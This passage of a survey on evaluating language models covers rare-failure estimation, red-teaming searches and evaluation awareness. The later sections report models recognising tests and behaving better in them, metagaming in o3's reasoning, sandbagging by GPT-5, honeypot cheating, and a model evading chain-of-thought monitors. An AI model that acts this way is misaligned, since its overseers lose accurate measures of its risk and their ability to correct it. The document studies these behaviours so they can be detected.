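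Yang and Pan trace the problem to averaging. At each step, ELF predicts something close to the average of the words that might fit, and a common word with a high probability pulls this average towards itself. They tested this by adding noise to human documents. The model lost 7% of the rare words when the strongest competing word had a very low probability, and 92% when it had a very high one. Sometimes it replaced them with invented words. One news summary reported the resignation of "Neyll", a Barcelona president who doesn't exist.

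Generative perplexity was misleading here. When Yang and Pan increased the refinement steps in the smallest ELF model from 16 to 64, perplexity improved from 44.5 to 19.0, but repetition of four-word phrases rose twelvefold.

ELF is a small research model, and ordinary language models may not have the same deficit. GPT-2 used rarer words from 0 to 1.27 times as often as people, depending only on the rule for choosing each word from its probabilities. Yang and Pan also found a way to repair ELF without retraining it. Their method picks out promising rare words partway through, then starts again with those words kept in place. This brought the overall share of rarer words to between 0.82 and 1.10 times the human rate. A model that uses rare words as often as people do can still put them in the wrong sentences.

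### Scoring text that already exists

All these comparisons start with text the model generated. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can instead supply the text and measure the probability the model assigns to it.

The simplest measure based on a model's probabilities is its log loss on held-out human text, which exposes omissions, such as a failure to write about cricket. Finding such a gap from samples would take far longer. If people use a word once in ten million words, a tester would need about 30 million words of samples before its absence was good evidence of a problem. But occasional gibberish barely affects the log loss.

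An average over all kinds of text also doesn't show what a model gets wrong. Linguists therefore use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Both sentences start with the same words, so the result depends on the probabilities of the verb and the words after it.

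Pairs like this let the tester choose the construction. In samples, a plural noun followed by a singular one and then a verb may not appear for pages, and a model that avoids constructions it handles badly will seem to have no trouble with them. The probabilities also show how narrowly the model passed. If it gives "are" 30% and "is" 20%, it passes, but it would still write "is" in two out of five samples that use either word. However, these pairs can only reveal problems with constructions that someone has thought to test.

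To measure the errors in whole sentences, a tester would need to know how likely people are to write each one, and nobody does. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, got around this by making an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to be learned, which meant they could calculate the true probability of every sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences of this output and tested them on 500,000 new ones. The error for each sentence $x$ was

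$$\text{error}(x)=\log p_M(x)-\log p_L(x)$$

where $p_M$ is the new model's probability and $p_L$ is the true one. A negative error means that the model considers the sentence less likely than it is.

The models underestimated the probability of most of the new sentences. This is unsurprising, because the average error on sentences from the language equals $-\mathrm{KL}(p_L\,|\,p_M)$, which is negative for every imperfect model. The rarer a sentence was, the more the models underestimated its probability, which is a more informative result. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the errors, but they eventually levelled off.

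Since the probabilities of all sentences add up to 1, the missing probability had to be on other sentences. LeBrun and colleagues looked for it by making up to 30 random changes to each test sentence, such as swapping two tokens or deleting one. The models gave the badly damaged sentences too much probability, so they had shifted probability from rare but well-formed sentences to ill-formed ones.

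Samples alone would hardly have revealed this, because a reader might notice an ill-formed sentence but not which of the millions of unusual, correct sentences had become too unlikely. The experiment used small models that are now old, and LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language probably has less structure than a real one. The experiment shows that a model can have this kind of error even when its average loss is fairly good, but not how large the error is in current models.

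### When the probabilities are hidden

To score a given text, researchers need the model's probability for every token in it, and a company that offers its model only as a text service may not provide these probabilities. In 2020 OpenAI's service showed token probabilities for GPT-3, and Arram Sabeti used them in his test of nonsense questions. In 2023 Renda and colleagues could not get the probabilities they needed from closed models such as GPT-4, so they ran that part of their study on LLaMA, whose weights were available.

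A tester who can't see a model's probabilities can only estimate them by sampling. If the model is asked to flip a coin, about 2,000 answers are enough to measure the share of heads to within two percentage points. Sampling is impractical for whole sentences because their probabilities are so small. In LeBrun and colleagues' artificial language, even the short question "so what's going to happen?" has a probability of about 1 in 36 million, so a tester would need billions of samples to measure it with any precision. Harmful answers that a model gives very rarely are hard to measure for the same reason.

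Asking a closed model which of two sentences is grammatical is no substitute for comparing the probabilities it gives them, because it might well choose the right sentence and still use the wrong verb in its own writing.

For some models, even the developers find it hard to calculate the probability of a given text. These include diffusion models and models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability that a reasoning model gives a particular answer depends on the reasoning it wrote first, so the developer would have to sample many chains of reasoning and average over them.

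## Failures too rare to turn up in a sample

A tester who finds no failures in a sample can't tell whether the model never fails or fails rarely, but can calculate how high the failure rate could still be. Some newer methods estimate rates far too low to measure by sampling. Others search for failures directly, which finds more of them but doesn't show how often they happen.

### What a clean test rules out

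Suppose a model fails in a fraction $p$ of its uses, and a tester samples $n$ uses independently. The chance that none of them fails is $(1-p)^n$. If the model failed once in 1,000 uses, fewer than one in 20,000 tests with 10,000 samples would be clean, so a clean test practically rules out that rate. If it failed once in 10,000 uses, 37% of such tests would be clean, so the tester can't rule that out. By convention, the limit is the rate at which a clean test has a 5% chance:

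$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

If $n$ independent outputs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate $p$ is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, since $\ln(0.05)$ is about $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ for small $p$.

With 10,000 clean samples, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, and at that rate a billion uses would produce 300,000 failures. The true number may be much lower or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the tester would need three billion clean samples. A clean test is also less reassuring than it seems, because a single failure among the 10,000 samples would only raise the bound from 0.03% to about 0.047%.

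The rule of three assumes that the tester recognises every failure. If the tester misses half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the samples are independent and resemble real use. Suppose a tester collects 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. If the model always fails on certain prompts and never on others, the repeated answers add no information, and the bound is 3% rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent answers would give.

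### Forecasting from the worst queries

One answer to a query shows only whether the model failed that time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show a particular bad behaviour. For example, a model might comply with a request for dangerous instructions only once in 5,000 attempts. A test with one answer per query would almost certainly miss this.

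The method uses only the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, since much of the risk often comes from these. A tester measures the probability for, say, 1,000 queries and keeps the ten highest values. The highest is an estimate for the worst query in 1,000, and one query in 100 reaches the tenth highest. The tester then fits a line to these ten points and extends it to estimate the probability for the worst query in 100,000 or a million.

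The line is straight only on a special scale. Each probability $p$ becomes a score $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, and the score that one query in $n$ reaches is roughly

$$\psi_n\approx\alpha\ln n+\beta$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. On this scale, every tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives $10^{-2.7}$, or about 1 in 460, for the worst query in 10,000. A further third gives about 1 in 60 for the worst query in 100,000.

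The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that the largest values from many different distributions follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern. They argue that it should apply to language models, but their main evidence is that the forecasts often work.

A model can also be risky when no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, the model will give about ten harmful answers and is almost certain to give at least one. The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the queries.

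### How good the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments they measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate it directly from the model's token probabilities.

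Forecasts of the worst query, made by fitting a line to the top ten scores, were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders, a factor of about 250. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7-order average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

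Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error, because a developer may rely on them and release an unsafe model. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

A model can give harmful information in many ways, and a single sentence represents them poorly. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a telltale keyword. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But 100 answers can hardly measure a probability below 1%, so there was much less room for error than in the main experiment.

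They also tested behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, for jobs such as sales or medical assistance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasting was hardest when no system prompt in the test set made the bad answer more likely than not. In these cases, the more elaborate method's forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, only slightly better than the bell curve's 0.18.

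In all these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers could approximate this by using past queries or a small trial release. But attackers change their queries once they learn what works, and a model that can distinguish tests from real use may answer the same query differently in each.

The forecasts also spanned at most about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six. Jones and colleagues argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic for a line fitted to ten points, especially since their forecasts usually got worse as the number of queries grew.

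### Making the rare event common

If a failure is much rarer than one in $n$, a tester with $n$ samples will almost always see no failures, whether the true probability is one in ten billion or far smaller. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), a paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested ways to estimate such small probabilities. They call the problem low probability estimation.

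One solution is importance sampling, in which the tester samples dangerous inputs more often than they normally occur and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Suppose one prompt in a million mentions a certain drug, and the model gives dangerous advice on half of those. The failure rate is then one in two million, so the tester would need about six million ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

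The tester could instead write 1,000 prompts, half of which mention the drug, and would see about 250 failures. Prompts about the drug are 500,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure counts as only 1/500,000 of a failure. The 250 failures then add up to 0.0005 failures in 1,000 prompts, which is one in two million. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{failure on }x]\right]$$

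where $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in real use, $q(x)$ is its probability in the test, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The tester has to know roughly where the failures are. If the model also gives dangerous advice about a second drug, which hardly any of the 1,000 prompts mention, the estimate will probably be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

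Wu and Hilton used the model itself to find inputs that produce a rare failure. Their models were small, with one, two or four layers, and ran at temperature 0. The inputs were random strings of a given type, such as hexadecimal digits or capital letters after "She screamed:". An output counted as a "failure" if the next token was one particular token. For each type of input, Wu and Hilton ran the model on more than four billion inputs to measure the tokens' true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method of estimating these probabilities only about 65,000 runs.

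They tried two versions of importance sampling. One estimates how much each input token raises the model's score for the target token, then makes tokens that raise the score more common in the sampled inputs. It treats each position separately, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. The other starts with a random input and repeatedly changes one token, usually keeping changes that raise the target's score. This lets it find such combinations. The first version worked better on the smallest models, and the second worked better on the larger ones.

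### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling works only if the tester can find inputs that make the model fail. Wu and Hilton's other approach needs only ordinary inputs, and uses the model's internal numbers on them to estimate how close the model comes to failing.

The simplest version uses logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. At temperature 0 the model picks the token with the highest logit, so the tester can record how far the target token's logit falls below the highest one on each input. If this shortfall averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, it has to drop five standard deviations, to zero, before the model picks the target. If the shortfall follows a bell curve, the chance of that is about one in 3.5 million. But very few real quantities follow a bell curve that far from the average, and this version did barely better than giving the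 same estimate for every token.

The other version uses the activations just before the model calculates its logits. It splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Suppose a failure requires two unusual conditions, one in each part, and each occurs in one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, they occur together in one input in 100 million. A tester with 65,000 inputs will see each condition about six or seven times, but will probably never see both together. The method pairs every first part with every second part, which gives more than four billion combinations from the same 65,000 inputs, and counts how many would produce the target token. The estimate will be too low if the two conditions tend to occur together.

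This version was clearly better than the bell curve, but both kinds of importance sampling were better still. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens, which a tester wouldn't normally have.

Extrapolation may still be necessary, because finding a failing input can be practically impossible. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string. Treating the output as random still gives an estimate of the chance that a random input will produce that string, which is one in $2^{256}$.

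A model might misbehave only when its input contains some signal that testers can't guess. ARC suggests constructing a distribution that gives every input the model could receive in real use at least a tiny probability, and then estimating the chance of a catastrophic action. Developers could also train the model to lower that estimate. If the estimate came from importance sampling, this would amount to finding inputs that cause such actions and training on them, which developers already do. If it came from extrapolation, the training might reduce failures that nobody has found.

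Neither of the two extrapolation methods could reliably do this today. If a harmful mechanism stays completely inactive on every sampled input, the activations and logits contain no trace of it to extrapolate from. Wu and Hilton also studied only single-token outputs, which they acknowledge developers could filter out. The behaviour people worry about, such as making and carrying out a harmful plan, takes many tokens.

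### Rare answers to one prompt

At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so a failure can be rare only if the prompts that cause it are rare. But chatbots usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can also get a bad answer once in a billion attempts. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses methods that physicists and chemists developed for studying rare molecular events to estimate how often this happens.

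They used TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on simple children's stories, and gave it the beginning of a story about a rhinoceros. Their example of a failure was text that is too hard for children, as measured by a readability formula based on the length of words and sentences. They started by favouring answers with a high score:

$$p_\lambda(x)\propto e^{\lambda\phi(x)}\,p(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's probability of answer $x$, $\phi(x)$ is the answer's readability score, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly high scores are favoured. If $\lambda$ is 1 and one answer scores 10 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other's increases by a factor of about 22,000.

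A program can't draw answers from this new distribution directly, so it starts with an existing answer and rewrites it repeatedly. Each time, it cuts the answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The program generally keeps the new answer if it scores higher, and only some of the time if it scores lower. In an example from their conference slides, Dorman and colleagues start with a sky that is "blue and cloudy. What day is it?", which scores −3.86. The model proposes "blue, radiant and dazzling", which scores 2.26, and the program accepts it. The next proposal, "blue, radiant and cloudy", scores 0.91 and has an 87% chance of acceptance, but the program happens to reject it.

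After millions of such steps, with $\lambda$ rising gradually, the program has collected many hard-to-read answers. It then corrects for how strongly it favoured each one, as in importance sampling, to estimate how often the model would normally write such answers.

Dorman and colleagues report estimating probabilities as low as $10^{-14}$ from around a million samples. Direct sampling with a million answers reaches only about $10^{-6}$, so they describe this as a $10^8$-fold improvement. That factor compares the smallest probabilities each method can reach, not their accuracy. Nobody could check an estimate of $10^{-14}$ by direct sampling, and for some of the rarest answers, doubling the number of steps changed the estimate by almost its full size. Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are probably the right order of magnitude.

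Many of the highest-scoring answers were gibberish, such as one about a friend called "Trurururu" that repeats "ru" dozens of times. The formula counts long words as difficult, so a program that searches for high scores will find extremely long ones. Once the repetition had started, the model gave a fairly high probability to more of it. This is a real flaw in the model, but a tester who looked only at the estimated probabilities would think they measured the chance of difficult vocabulary.

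The method also needs a score that rises gradually as an answer gets closer to failing. A readability score does, but a test for dangerous instructions might give 0 to nearly every answer and 1 to a very few, so its scores couldn't guide the program toward a failure. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a related score that varies smoothly, but someone would have to design one for each kind of failure. They haven't yet tried the method on a safety measure or a large model.

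The number of tokens needed is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Each analysis took on the order of a billion tokens for a single prompt, and Google reported that Gemini processed about $10^{15}$ tokens a month, or a billion every few seconds. To cover many more prompts, Dorman and colleagues propose estimating how often rare answers occur for a few prompts and then extrapolating, as Jones and colleagues do.

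### Searching for failures

Finding failures is easier than measuring how common they are. In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) imagined an auditor who can draw 1,000 answers to a question such as "Can I fire an employee for being pregnant?" and wants to find any that are "yes". New York City's official chatbot for business owners had given illegal advice of this kind.

The method varies the temperature from one answer to the next, so that unlikely openings like "Yes, you can" come up more often. A harmful answer often needs only one or two unlikely words at the start, after which the rest follows naturally. On six questions and two small models, the method found 3 to 64 harmful answers per 1,000, while ordinary sampling found 0 to 17. For the question about pregnancy, it found 43 with each model and ordinary sampling found none. People had to read the answers, and the method still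 explored only a tiny fraction of what the models could have written.

Testers looking for factual errors have to choose among millions of possible questions. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called stochastic error ascent, which uses the errors already found to decide where to look next. It starts with 40 random paragraphs from Wikipedia. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each one, in several wordings so that a wrong answer caused by phrasing isn't mistaken for a gap in knowledge. If the tested model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the program asks about paragraphs with similar content next. It drops any starting point that stops leading to errors.

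A model that is wrong about one obscure medieval battle may well be wrong about others, so error rates rose as the search continued. Across eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the average error rate was 38%, compared with 30% for AutoBencher, an earlier method for building difficult tests. Song and colleagues also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as were found by a method in which a model invents its own tasks. That comparison is less clear, because it counts failed tasks for one method and badly answered paragraphs for the other.

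Developers also search for harmful behaviour by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model fail. In automated red-teaming, one model writes prompts, the tested model answers, and a third model or a program judges the answers. The first model then writes variations on the prompts that came closest to producing a harmful answer. Testers with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely.

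Forecasts can help with such a search. Jones and colleagues considered a red team that could use either an expensive model to write a few good prompts or a cheap one to write many worse ones. From a small trial of each, their method picked the better option 63% of the time, versus 54% for always making the same choice. It was right 79% of the time when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

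### What a search can't count

A search looks where failures are likely, so it finds more of them, and its failure rate isn't the rate that users will meet. Bell and Fonseca got 43 harmful answers in 1,000, a rate of 4.3%, but neither model gave a harmful answer to the same question in 1,000 ordinary samples. By the rule of three, the true rate under those ordinary settings is probably below 0.3%. The 38% error rate from stochastic error ascent applies to paragraphs the program chose because the models were likely to get them wrong, and it would probably have been different if the search had stopped earlier or gone on longer.

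Bell and Fonseca recorded a probability for each answer under the original settings, but they averaged it per token. If a 30-token answer averages 0.5 per token, the probability of that exact answer is about one in a billion. To get the rate of harmful answers, a tester would have to add up the probabilities of every wording of every harmful answer, including those the search didn't find.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become a form of importance sampling if the tester can calculate the weights, which requires knowing how often real users would type each prompt and how often the red team would. A company might estimate the users' frequency from its records, at least for common prompts. The red team's frequency is very hard to know when the prompts are invented by a person or by a model that learns from its earlier attempts.

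Jones and colleagues note that a search may find a failure so rare that no user would ever encounter it, or miss a common one because it tried the wrong kind of prompt. A search that finds no failures also gives no equivalent of the 3/n bound. If a red team tries 10,000 prompts about weapons and the model refuses them all, the result gives no upper limit on how often the model gives bad medical advice.

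A rare failure can also become more common after release. Suppose one prompt makes a model reveal private data, and ordinary users type it about once in ten billion requests. A random test would almost certainly miss it, and a developer might reasonably ignore it. But if someone finds the prompt and posts it online, thousands of people could use it the next day.

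## Models that behave differently when they are tested

The previous section's estimates of rare failures are valid only if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. If it recognises tests and behaves better in them, more samples will give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, but that rate will still be lower than the rate in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises every test, 10,000 test samples will contain no failures, and the 3/n rule will give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. A million samples would lower the bound to 0.0003%, even further below the real rate of 1%.

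A model may recognise only some of its tests. If it recognises a share $r$ of them, the failure rate in testing is

$$p_{\text{test}}=r\,p_{\text{recognised}}+(1-r)\,p_{\text{unrecognised}}$$

If $r$ is 90%, the model in the example will fail in 0.1% of tests, a tenth of the real rate. More samples reduce the random error in this figure but can't correct the bias.

A test can also exaggerate how dangerous a model is. A model might delete files in a test because it treats them as fake, although it would leave a company's real files alone.

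### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition of a test. One way to measure it is to show the model a transcript of a conversation or an agent's work and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Joe Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine models and 1,000 transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gives the study's best AUROC as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

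Li and colleagues tried 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. After reading each transcript, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to hurt anyone. Each transcript's score was the share of the model's answers that indicated a test. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

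A model can score as more or less aware of being tested depending on which chatbots supplied the real conversations. In a separate experiment, six models all judged conversations with Claude to be more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini models.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on OpenAI's own data, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of standard test as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Many of these mislabelled conversations came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

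These experiments show whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but it might never do so unprompted. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on awareness, although this holds only if the models answer honestly.

### Stated and silent awareness

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Testers can search it for remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment", meaning a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

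In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the share of alignment-test samples containing such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) adds that this stage of training was meant to improve o3's abilities. It included no alignment tests and came before any safety training.

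o3 never made these remarks when it took tests of ability, so it hadn't simply learned to call everything an alignment test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend either, because in a test about falsifying logs, o3 reasoned about grading and oversight more and more often while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call this kind of reasoning metagaming.

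By the time OpenAI released o3, metagaming in the log test had fallen from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't tell whether o3 had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

Models can recognise a test without mentioning it, which makes it hard to correct the results by discarding the samples in which they do mention it. Suppose the model in the earlier example recognises 9,000 of 10,000 tests but mentions this in only half of them. After discarding those 4,500, the tester has 5,500 samples with about ten failures, a rate of 0.18%, when the true rate is more than five times that.

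Developers now regularly discuss the problem in the system cards they publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported significantly more stated awareness of being tested than in earlier models. Its card for Claude Mythos 5 called the rates of evaluation awareness "significant, and not always verbalized".

In automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal states and a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of awareness of being tested seemed to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or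 no estimate of whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its alignment tests. OpenAI later found more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Li and colleagues, working outside Google, measured evaluation awareness in Google's models and found that AUROC rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to near American levels within a few months.

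Stated awareness of being tested doesn't always increase from one model to the next. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. That could mean Sol recognised fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test and still behave as it would have otherwise. To find out whether recognising the test affects its behaviour, researchers have to change how aware the model is of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes.

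*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured how often two models cheated on a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts with the original prompt, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task. The sentence might also have acted as a hint to behave well, which is different from the model working out for itself that it was in a test.

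Anthropic changed the model instead of the prompt, weakening internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, as Apollo's head describes in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of being tested had been making it look safer, although weakening the features might also have had other effects.

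*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes other results that conflict. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff inserted statements of awareness of being tested into the reasoning of open models and found little effect on their behaviour. Aranguri and Bloom found that stating this awareness made Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, refuse more requests in one safety test.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although their output mentioned being in a test far more often there (57.0% to 83.7% of cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use).

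The difference seems to depend on what the models guessed the test was measuring. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match the test cases to real ones, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions.

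### Recognisable exams

A sceptic might reply that much of this awareness only shows how artificial the tests are. Anyone who opens a booklet of numbered questions knows it is an exam, and we can't infer from that whether they would cheat elsewhere. Williams and colleagues read GPT-5.2's reasoning and found that it had relied largely on obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

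*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) supports part of this argument. The open models in the study relied mostly on format to spot tests, and their answers became unreliable when the texts were rewritten. But their internal activations still held the distinction, since a linear probe (a simple classifier) trained on those activations could separate the two kinds of text with an AUROC of at least 0.98.

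The prompt can also encourage awareness of being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* studied open models in scenarios designed to tempt them into harmful actions. Awareness depended on how plausible the task was, and it disappeared, even in capable models, when the researchers removed instructions asking the model to reflect on its own thinking.

In one of the tests, o3 was even told that it was being evaluated. But this test is also evidence against the sceptic. In one version, a high score would prevent o3's release, and in the other a low score would. o3 was told about the evaluation in both, but its reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first, where it had a reason to do badly on purpose.

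If models recognise tests because the tests are clumsy, better tests should make this less common. But according to Infobae, OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because stronger models notice smaller inconsistencies. Even if clumsy tests are the only cause, a model that treats a test scenario as fiction may behave differently in a real one.

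Testers can measure a model's behaviour and its ability to recognise a test in the same study. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), conducted for the UK AI Security Institute, placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. It also checked whether the models could distinguish the scenarios from real use, and whether they tended to do so without being asked.

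### Abilities that tests miss

Tests can also underestimate what a model can do, sometimes only because the tester used a poor prompt. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them* (2022), Suzgun and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on especially hard benchmark tasks. One was Web of Lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth. With the standard prompt, PaLM models of every size scored about 50%, the same as guessing. With a prompt that got them to reason step by step, and no further training, the smallest model still scored about 45%, but the largest scored nearly 100%.

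Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. This is harder if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. In a test where a high score would prevent its release, the released version of o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% earlier in training.

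Chain-of-thought monitoring can miss sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when researchers pushed it to evade the monitors. This does not show that Astra hides sandbagging without being instructed to.

Psychologists face a similar problem with patients who fake memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows their solution, which is to look for scores well below what guessing would produce. Someone who knows none of the answers to 100 questions with four options each will get about 25 right by guessing, and 10 or fewer only about once in 7,000 tests. A score that low suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

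When the prompt told them to do badly, the small models in that study favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers, so this warning sign didn't appear in their scores. The check would also miss a model that could score 90% but deliberately scored 60%.

In experiments so far, fine-tuning has worked better than prompting at revealing abilities that models hide. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify which ones did. Better prompts didn't reliably reveal the hidden ability, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance.

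Fine-tuning sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in scores afterward doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know how capable a model could become. But the red team had trained these models to underperform, and sandbagging that arises in other ways might be harder to remove. Fine-tuning on a demonstration also requires someone who can supply a correct demonstration.

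### Tests built from real conversations

If models recognise invented tests, one solution is to test them with real requests. Williams and colleagues do this with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

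Awareness in the simulations was close to its level in real use. For GPT-5.2, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations. Metagaming, one of the three, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations but in 62% to 76% of samples from traditional alignment tests.

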